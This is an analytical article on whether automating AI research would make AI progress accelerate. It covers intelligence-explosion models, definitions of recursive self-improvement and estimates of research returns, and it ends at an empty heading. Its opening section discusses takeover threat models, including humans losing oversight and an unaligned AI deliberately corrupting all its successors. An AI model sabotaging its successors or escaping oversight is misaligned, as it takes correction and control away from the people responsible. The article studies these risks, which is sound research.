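# Returns to automated AI research as a premise in AI takeover arguments

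## What is the premise about automated AI research?

A takeover argument is an argument that AI systems, or a small group of people using them, could gain power that nobody else can check. Many such arguments rest on the premise that AI capabilities will rise very fast once AI systems do the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good gave the premise its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is such an activity, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

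Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition. The worry about control is older than the phrase "intelligence explosion". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

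Good defines the machine as a better designer than the people who built it, so it can improve on their work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's forecast also depends on an unstated step. The process has to repeat, with the first AI system building a second, the second a third, and so on. Repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages only 5%, the next 2.5%, and every later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion needs short rounds and gains that hold up from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers stated part of this requirement in 2010 as a "proportionality thesis" (Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). It holds that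 more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which is not true of the halving series.

Today's takeover arguments usually place Good's step inside a longer chain, in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates. Then either one system or developer pulls far ahead of everyone else, or capabilities advance faster than people can oversee them, and humans lose control. In 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a joint statement saying there was a real risk that automated research would push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the statement.

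The later links depend on speed to differing degrees. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes from fast progress to danger: society has too little time to adapt, humans lose oversight of research they no longer do, and whoever holds the best systems escapes the checks that others provide. The first route depends on pace by definition. The third often does too, because if progress runs ten times faster than before, a developer with a three-month lead is ahead by what used to be two and a half years of work. The second need not depend on pace. Ord notes that a single unaligned AI in charge of research could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and it could do so at any pace. A takeover argument based on corrupted successors therefore depends more on automation than on acceleration. The other arguments rely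 heavily on the premise at issue, that automating AI research would accelerate it.

### Three claims in the same words

The weakest version of the premise is that AI speeds up AI research, so that progress is some number of times faster than at an earlier date. A stronger version is that the acceleration sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that AI systems can keep making faster without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

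The strongest version of the premise is that automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues use this term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical extreme where capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The looser definition suits takeover arguments better, since a takeover doesn't require infinite capability.

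AI can speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration or fitting a decade of progress into months. Suppose a laboratory's researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms every year, and adopting AI assistants cuts the doubling time to six months. Each later advance makes the assistants a little more useful and the next advance a little harder to find, and the two effects cancel. Ten years later, a doubling still takes six months. The laboratory makes as much progress in five years as it would have made in ten at the old pace, but its pace has not risen since it adopted the assistants.

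Actual AI research in 2026 may have been in a similar position. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. In a calculation they describe as very rough, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is too weak for acceleration to sustain itself, though they think it is strengthening.

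Self-sustaining acceleration does not guarantee an explosion. If the pace of progress rises by 5% a year, it takes 47 years to become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software, which seems right if the first speed-up is modest. But a single large jump could in principle have the same effect. If full automation immediately made progress 24 times faster, two years of progress at the old pace would fit into a month, even if the pace never rose again. How much that would matter depends on how long the new pace lasted.

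The speed of AI progress alone, even a steep rise in benchmark scores, also doesn't show which of the three claims is true. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number much like the one for an epidemic. If a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next generation, the number is above one and gains amplify; if it leads to a smaller one, the number is below one and gains die away. In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be rapid while the number is below one. Progress can also look ordinary for a while after the number passes one.

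### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the debate uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but people mean incompatible things by it. Two researchers at METR described the disagreement in a July 2026 note. Everyone agrees that RSI involves what models can do feeding back into how models improve. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback as RSI. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, require feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and still others require full autonomy. The two researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes.

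Some definitions require autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Ord's definition is broader and includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and even cases where the gains soon taper off.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) also has an older, narrower sense that is still in use. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed RSI in 2008, it meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, not a company replacing its human researchers with AI ones. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes nearly the same distinction, between "easy" RSI, where AI researchers build other and better AIs, and "hard" RSI, where an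 AI changes its own design and keeps its memories and goals.

| What counts as RSI | Who uses it so | Must AI work without humans? | Must progress keep getting faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement | Karpathy, Musk, Ord | No | No |
| Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Lambert | No | Yes |
| An AI that designs and builds its successor alone | Anthropic | Yes | No |
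| An AI that rewrites its own algorithm | Yudkowsky in 2008, according to Lermen | Yes | No |

The two right-hand columns vary independently, and arguments go wrong when they overlook this. A fully autonomous system might build successors whose gains shrink each time, as in the halving series. Conversely, Anthropic describes a future in which humans still choose research directions and judge results while efficiency gains compound. Evidence about whether AI can do research alone therefore doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate.

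Automation comes in degrees. Cunningham's survey includes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can just barely keep the work going without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when the field would move faster without the humans. A laboratory could reach adequacy while its AI researchers were still far worse than its human ones, and this would not lead to explosive progress.

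### How AI gets better

Building a leading AI model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to filter the text a model learns from. The researcher trains small models with and without the change and compares them, which uses experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. If the change helps, the team has to judge whether it will also help a model many times larger. The ideas that pass go into the final training run, which can last three months or more and produces the model that customers use.

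Experiments use far more computing power than final training runs do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. A company can use it to run copies of its model as researchers, so inference compute can supply research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could get 20 million researcher-days of work every day this way, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and they divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models produced in one set of research tests on work lasting up to eight hours. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need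 no more compute to run than today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so even the low end of 2 million researcher-days a day would be an enormous expansion. These companies have not disclosed how much inference compute they already devote to research. OpenAI has reported only that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

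AI progress can come from hardware, meaning more or better chips, or from software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods behind AI. AI can help with both, but new chips must be made in factories that take years to build, whereas a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. Most versions of the premise therefore concern a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the software and the better AI then does more or better research on the same chips. There is also a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips.

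Software progress takes two forms. An efficiency improvement lets AI do the same work with less computing power. If a company halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, it can run twice as many, but none of them can do anything new. A capability improvement lets AI do tasks that it could not do before. The two overlap, since a more efficient training method also lets a company train a more capable model on the chips it has. Ord observes that much recent modelling tracks only efficiency and so describes a "labour explosion", a vast growth in the number of AI workers of fixed ability. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, because they could also help make AI smarter. Even so, a model that yields a billion competent researchers does not show that AI will become the superhuman strategist that some takeover arguments need.

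Capability can also grow unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider world, and they think an acceleration in the narrow skills is more likely in the near term. Salvaggio similarly objects that recent gains have come largely in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and need not carry over to the other abilities that research requires. A research loop that runs on checkable tasks might speed up dramatically and produce systems that are formidable hackers but have no special talent for persuasion or politics.

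Whether the loop produces a speed-up, a self-sustaining acceleration or an explosion depends on five things:

- Returns to research effort: how many times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles.
- Computing power: whether a fixed stock of chips can run enough experiments to keep a fast-growing AI workforce productive.
- Tasks left to humans: how far the work that AI cannot do holds back the work that it can.
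- Time per round: how soon an improved system can take over research from its predecessor, when a training run alone may last months.
- Ceiling: how much better AI software can get before it meets computational or physical limits.

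## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it fade?

In a software feedback loop, each improvement gives a laboratory more or better AI researchers, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates these opposing effects with a small example.

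Suppose a laboratory has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of AI researchers doubles each time. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

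### Jones's law of idea production

The usual mathematical form of this contest comes from economics. Leading growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially, while growth stayed roughly constant. Jones proposed a different law:

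dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The duplication parameter, λ, describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times faster (2^0.7), because they partly repeat or obstruct one another's work. The idea-difficulty parameter, β, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

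(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve halves each time technology doubles. A fixed workforce therefore cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, in which case technology grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If the workforce doubles every ten years and r is 0.5, technology doubles every twenty. In Jones's economy, the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population growth, which better technology does not speed up, so there is no runaway growth.

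### When the technology supplies the researchers

Suppose now that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently the AI runs. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is proportional to A. Writing L = kA, where k depends on the stock of computing power, turns Jones's law into

dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c is the constant δk^λ. The growth rate is then c A^(λ−β). The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff took a similar step in 1985, as Ord points out, with AI workers who speed up the improvement of chips.

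A doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement and the acceleration sustains itself. At the threshold, where r equals 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but every doubling takes longer than the last.

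Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The two versions of r are easy to confuse because they cross 1 at the same point and are equal when β is 1. Elsewhere they differ. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 in the sense used here and 1.5 in Ord's.

### From the threshold to a timetable

Chan and colleagues apply this model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research, so r is about 1.39 and λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 1.31 times faster, so the next one takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances take to halve the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take about 17 months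 in total.

The table compares their case with a steady case and a fading one. In the fading case, λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| Length in months | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
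| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 | 41 | 107 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times better in the accelerating case and eight times better in the fading one. But the gap is small at first. The second doubling takes 3.4 months when progress accelerates and 5.5 when it fades, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

The calculation starts from the recent pace of software progress, so it leaves out any jump from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. Forethought guesses that such a jump could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, a tenfold rise in pace would take just under four months instead of 17. In the equation, the size of the jump depends on c, and what happens afterwards depends separately on λ−β, so a large jump can come before a fade.

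Forethought works through such a case, with r = 0.7 and no duplication between researchers. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Forethought roughly compares this with the yearly gain in the capacity of leading AI systems at the time, including the gain from extra chips. A takeover argument that needs only one very fast year could therefore hold even if r is below 1, provided the initial jump is large enough.

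When r is above 1, the speed at which progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary even when their ratio stays the same. The value λ = 1.40 is unusual. Jones's law normally keeps λ at or below 1, whereas 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would put r just below 1 and remove the acceleration, but β should probably be lowered too, because only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data when researchers and software both grow at steady rates. With λ = 1 and the same r of 1.39, β is about 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months.

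*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random moments instead of continuously. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the timing becomes uncertain even when λ and β are known exactly. With the values of Chan and colleagues and improvements that each double software quality, the infinite series of doublings takes 19 months on average, and between about 10 and 32 months in nine runs out of ten.

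Uncertainty about r matters more for the slow cases, because an r barely above 1 produces barely noticeable acceleration. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of r values that matches the uncertainty in one published estimate. About 74% of the distribution lies above 1. In those cases, the model's growth reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, but it takes more than five years in 15% of them and more than ten in 7%.

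The value of r also doesn't determine how far the acceleration will go, because r can change along the way. As Chan and colleagues note, it must eventually fall below 1, since software on a fixed set of chips must reach computational or physical limits. At the limit, r is zero because extra research achieves nothing. If r stayed at 1.39 for three doublings and then dropped below 1, progress would peak at about 2.3 times its starting pace. For progress to become ten times faster, software would have to improve about 370-fold on the same chips, with r staying at 1.39 throughout. The 17-month figure therefore assumes that software has a lot of room left to improve, as well as an r above 1.

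### Does progress follow a power law?

In the accelerating case, the first nine doublings take 17 months, and the infinitely many that remain fit into the next two. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it rises past every finite level, which mathematicians call a singularity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues recalled this example a month before that date and noted that the population was still finite.

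Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. The curve might still describe a long stretch of real progress, as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later levels off. Ord objects to the form of the equation. When the speed of progress is a power of A, there are only three possibilities: growth is slower than exponential if the power is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and leads to a singularity if it is above 1. Anyone who uses this form and finds faster-than-exponential growth therefore also gets a singularity from the choice of equation, whatever the data show.

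More generally, let the speed of progress be any positive function f(A). A small gain dA then takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach any level. If the total stays finite as A goes to infinity, there is a singularity. Otherwise, A is finite on every date, however fast it rises.

The function A log A falls between exponential growth and a singularity. The growth rate is proportional to log A, so it keeps rising, but the sum of the times is infinite. A then grows as a double exponential, which might pass 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million at equal intervals. Some of the growth paths that Ord classifies are these:

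| Speed of progress, dA/dt, proportional to | Path of A over time | Does the growth rate keep rising? | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | Straight line | No | No |
| √A | Quadratic | No | No |
| A | Exponential | No | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | Yes | No |
| A log A · log(log A) | Triple exponential | Yes | No |
| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic | Yes | Yes |
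| A² | Hyperbolic | Yes | Yes |

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once each round of the loop takes some minimum time.

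The difference matters well before growth becomes infinite. Suppose there are a million AI researchers at the start and software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Under A log A, doubling the workforce raises the growth rate by only 5%, compared with 31% in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Progress would take about 17 years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months, and software would have to improve by a factor of 10^54 along the way, which is physically impossible. If the logarithm started from ten researchers instead of a million, progress would become ten times faster in just under three years. Showing that growth is faster than exponential therefore gives very little evidence about whether years of progress will fit into months.

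Forethought defends the power law on theoretical and empirical grounds. In theory, easier ideas come first and each idea improves software by some percentage, so steady progress requires research effort to keep multiplying. Empirically, similar relationships have held in other technologies. Transistors and solar panels, for example, became cheaper by a steady percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, for decades and across several orders of magnitude. This is decent evidence that a power law can last a long time, but most of it concerns production, where firms learn by doing, and none of these technologies automated the research that improved it. Forethought itself lists the formula among the assumptions that could overturn its analysis if mistaken.

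Measurements alone may not show whether a singularity will occur. That depends on how f(A) behaves as A increases without limit, so returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite on every date, even though the first few months look like the start of a singularity.

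### What the model takes for granted

The derivation replaced L with kA, which assumes that AI does every research task from the start. While humans still do some of the work, labour need not rise in proportion to A, and the threshold changes. The model also holds computing power fixed and assumes it never runs short. Chan and colleagues leave out bottlenecks from both computing power and data for simplicity, which implies that a workforce 500 times larger could test all its ideas on the same chips.

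In the model, improved AI is also used for further research instantly. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the singularity, however large r is, though growth can still be faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and the values of Chan and colleagues, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run.

Equations like Jones's may also not hold in an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested them on growth of a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, whereas an explosion would involve far faster growth and a workforce far larger than any in the data. At some size, adding researchers must stop helping, because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

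The hardest assumption to check is that a single number, A, can represent the quality of AI. If A measures efficiency, labour is proportional to A, but the model then describes only Ord's labour explosion, not an explosion of intelligence. Capability improvements have to enter the model some other way, so Forethought counts one as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. The algebra still works, but this leaves open how to measure a smarter researcher's output in units of ordinary researchers.

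Chan and colleagues instead let A measure training efficiency, and assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and changing it can change whether progress accelerates or fades, even if λ and β are exactly right. If a doubling of A multiplied effective labour by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, because one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, progress would accelerate when 1.5λ exceeds β. The fading case in the table, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, would then accelerate slowly, since 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. If a doubling of A multiplied effective labour by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, the accelerating case, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, would fade, since 0.7 × 1.40 is 0.98.

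The scale used to measure A is also a choice. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But each fixed gain in rating multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so their progress measured in odds is exponential. Ord notes that whether AI progress counts as faster than exponential can depend on such a choice, whereas a singularity in a quantity is also a singularity in its logarithm. Even a real singularity may be less dramatic than it sounds. If A were the average time an AI system works between mistakes on some set of tasks, A would become infinite once the system stopped making mistakes on those tasks, but the system might still be poor at everything else.

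## What do past data say about returns to AI research?

Economists had measured something close to r in other fields before anyone tried to measure it for AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) studied research productivity, defined as a field's growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce that growth. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the count also includes money spent on equipment.

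The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Research productivity in chips therefore halved about every ten years. Across the whole US economy, it halved about every 13 years.

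These results don't rule out acceleration, because research productivity falls in any field where ideas get harder to find, whether r is 0.3 or 5. The value of r depends on how much the technology improved relative to the growth in research effort. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which puts r at about 5. In the US economy, technology improved more slowly than research effort grew, and the figures of Bloom and colleagues put r at roughly a third. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, yet each doubling of research effort produced far more progress in chips. If better chips could do all the research on chips, an r of 5 would be more than enough for acceleration.

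Forethought gives similar figures for the cost of computing. For hardware in general, the cost halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending, compared with about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high. Studies like that of Bloom and colleagues count equipment as well as labour as research input. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only labour grows, as it would in a software feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips.

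### Estimates for AI

The same method works for AI. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An estimate of r based on human research should also apply to AI researchers, since they would face the same supply of undiscovered ideas.

Forethought gives a simple example for algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year. The numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so r is around 4. Forethought warns readers not to rely on this figure. If the relevant research effort actually grew by 14% a year, r would be 2.

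Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, working with the research group Epoch AI, developed more careful statistical methods in 2024. They estimated r at 0.83 for chess programs and 1.4 for image recognition, where they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Their central estimates for three other areas were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how much data AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

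Chan and colleagues took the λ and β behind their 17-month timetable from a 2025 analysis that Ho wrote with Parker Whitfill, also for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They combined existing estimates of how fast software was improving in each subfield with publication counts, their measure of research effort.

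Other estimates adjust results like these. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates 1.2 for the moment when AI takes over all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets 1.07 from data that give most weight to the cost of running AI. This figure is one half of a two-part test for acceleration.

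| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, with growing computing power | None given | 1–4 |
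| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, on fixed chips | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software at full automation, on fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, mainly the cost of running it | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models are 90% intervals, and those for chess and from Tadepalli are 95% intervals. Forethought's ranges are judgments about what is plausible.

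Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. The only statistical interval entirely above 1 is the one for language models. Chess has the only central value below 1. It also has the best data, because the ratings of chess programs give a series of measurements over time, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for their three subfields. However, Forethought considers chess less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition.

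The estimates also rely heavily on one another. Ho and Whitfill used the statistical method of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. Forethought's August estimate starts from their figure of 1.4 for image recognition, and its March estimate draws on the same figure. Tadepalli took the growth of research staff partly from Ho and Whitfill. If the method or the image-recognition data are misleading, several rows of the table are wrong.

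Forethought's August estimate shows how much judgment can go into a single number. It starts from 1.4 and changes it in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
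| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r. Forethought chose the factor of 2 based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. With every other step unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a final r of 1.02, and a factor of 2.5 would give 1.5. The data supply only the starting value, and whether r ends up above 1 depends mostly on the adjustments. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at only about 60%.

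### Credit that belongs to computing power

All the estimates for AI come from years in which computing power grew along with the number of researchers. More chips let researchers run more experiments and test algorithms at new scales. Attributing all the resulting progress to researchers therefore overstates how much a growing AI workforce could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

A second calculation by Ho and Whitfill uses figures for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, together with a general estimate that the training efficiency of language models triples each year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. If staff were the only research input, r would be about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill also count computing power as an input and give it two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up roughly that share of research spending.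 This lowers r to about 0.96.

Even the 0.96 estimate is for a company whose computing power is growing fast. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower still, and how much lower depends on how well extra labour can replace computing power. Under one simple assumption about this, Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates by three, which lowers even the language model figure to about 0.6.

Growth in computing power can also inflate measures of software progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Tadepalli, they retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the computing power of leading models. They explained a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more as training runs get larger contributed a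 factor of about 2,700, and all the others together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of these scale-dependent innovations. It brings large gains in large training runs and relatively small gains in small ones. Suppose a new design cuts the computing power needed for a small run by half and for a large run by 90%. As a company moves from small runs to large ones, the design's efficiency gain rises from twofold to tenfold without any further innovation. The measured growth of software efficiency includes this increase, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

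Software improved by about 9% a year if we count only the gains that don't depend on scale. Dividing that by the recent growth rate of staff at leading laboratories gives an r of about 0.1, which is almost certainly too low. A company that automates its research will already be doing very large training runs, so a new idea that works only at large scale would help immediately. The finding is good evidence that historical estimates of r are too high for a software feedback loop, but it doesn't show by how much.

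Forethought's August estimate partly corrects for this problem, using an older comparison from image recognition. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's method, which does not hold performance fixed, gave a halving time of nine months. Forethought therefore multiplied r by nine-sixteenths, a cut of 44%. A cut of 53% would have brought its final figure below 1. Work by Gundlach and colleagues that came out a few months later suggests that the right correction for language models could be larger than that.

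### Flaws in both halves of the ratio

Publications are a poor measure of research effort. Many people who train models at AI companies publish little, and ideas also cross from one field to another. For example, transformers use "residual connections", shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, which were developed in large part through work on image recognition. A count of language papers misses that work, and adding all image recognition papers would not fix the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

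The calculation of r uses only growth rates, so leaving out some research effort doesn't bias the result if the omitted effort grows as fast as the rest. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, in which case a measure based on companies alone would overstate the growth of effort and understate r. For example, if effort at companies doubles every 12 months but all relevant effort, including academic research, doubles every 18 months, the true r is 1.5 times the measured one. Ho and Whitfill also consider it possible that academic ideas seldom work at the scale of leading models, which would make the bias smaller.

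The measure of software progress has a different flaw. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little computing power each AI researcher needs to run. The two are related but need not improve at the same rate. Forethought's August report estimates, from research on how to balance model size against training data, that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in inference efficiency. That would turn an r of 1.4 into an r between 0.7 and 1.4. Forethought settles on about 1, then raises this to between 1 and 2 because companies have other ways to reduce the computing power models need to run, such as training a small model to imitate a large one or storing a model's numbers less precisely.

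Tadepalli's more direct evidence on inference comes from a study of the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of better hardware, the price fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Dividing this rate by the growth of laboratory staff gives an r of about 1.4. Because the study covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, including the very low one from Gundlach and colleagues. Taken separately, the four estimates give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods, as the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012.

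Another reason for caution is that λ averages 1.40 across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields, well above the usual maximum of 1. They accept that such values are unrealistic, attribute them partly to thin data, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right.

If the model is correct, that is a reasonable hope. The data determine only the ratio, so the figure of 1.40 may come largely from the starting assumptions of the statistical method. But we would also expect a λ above 1 if the model left out an input that grew alongside the number of researchers, most obviously computing power. The model would then attribute to researchers progress that came from chips, making both λ and r too high.

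### Why r could be higher

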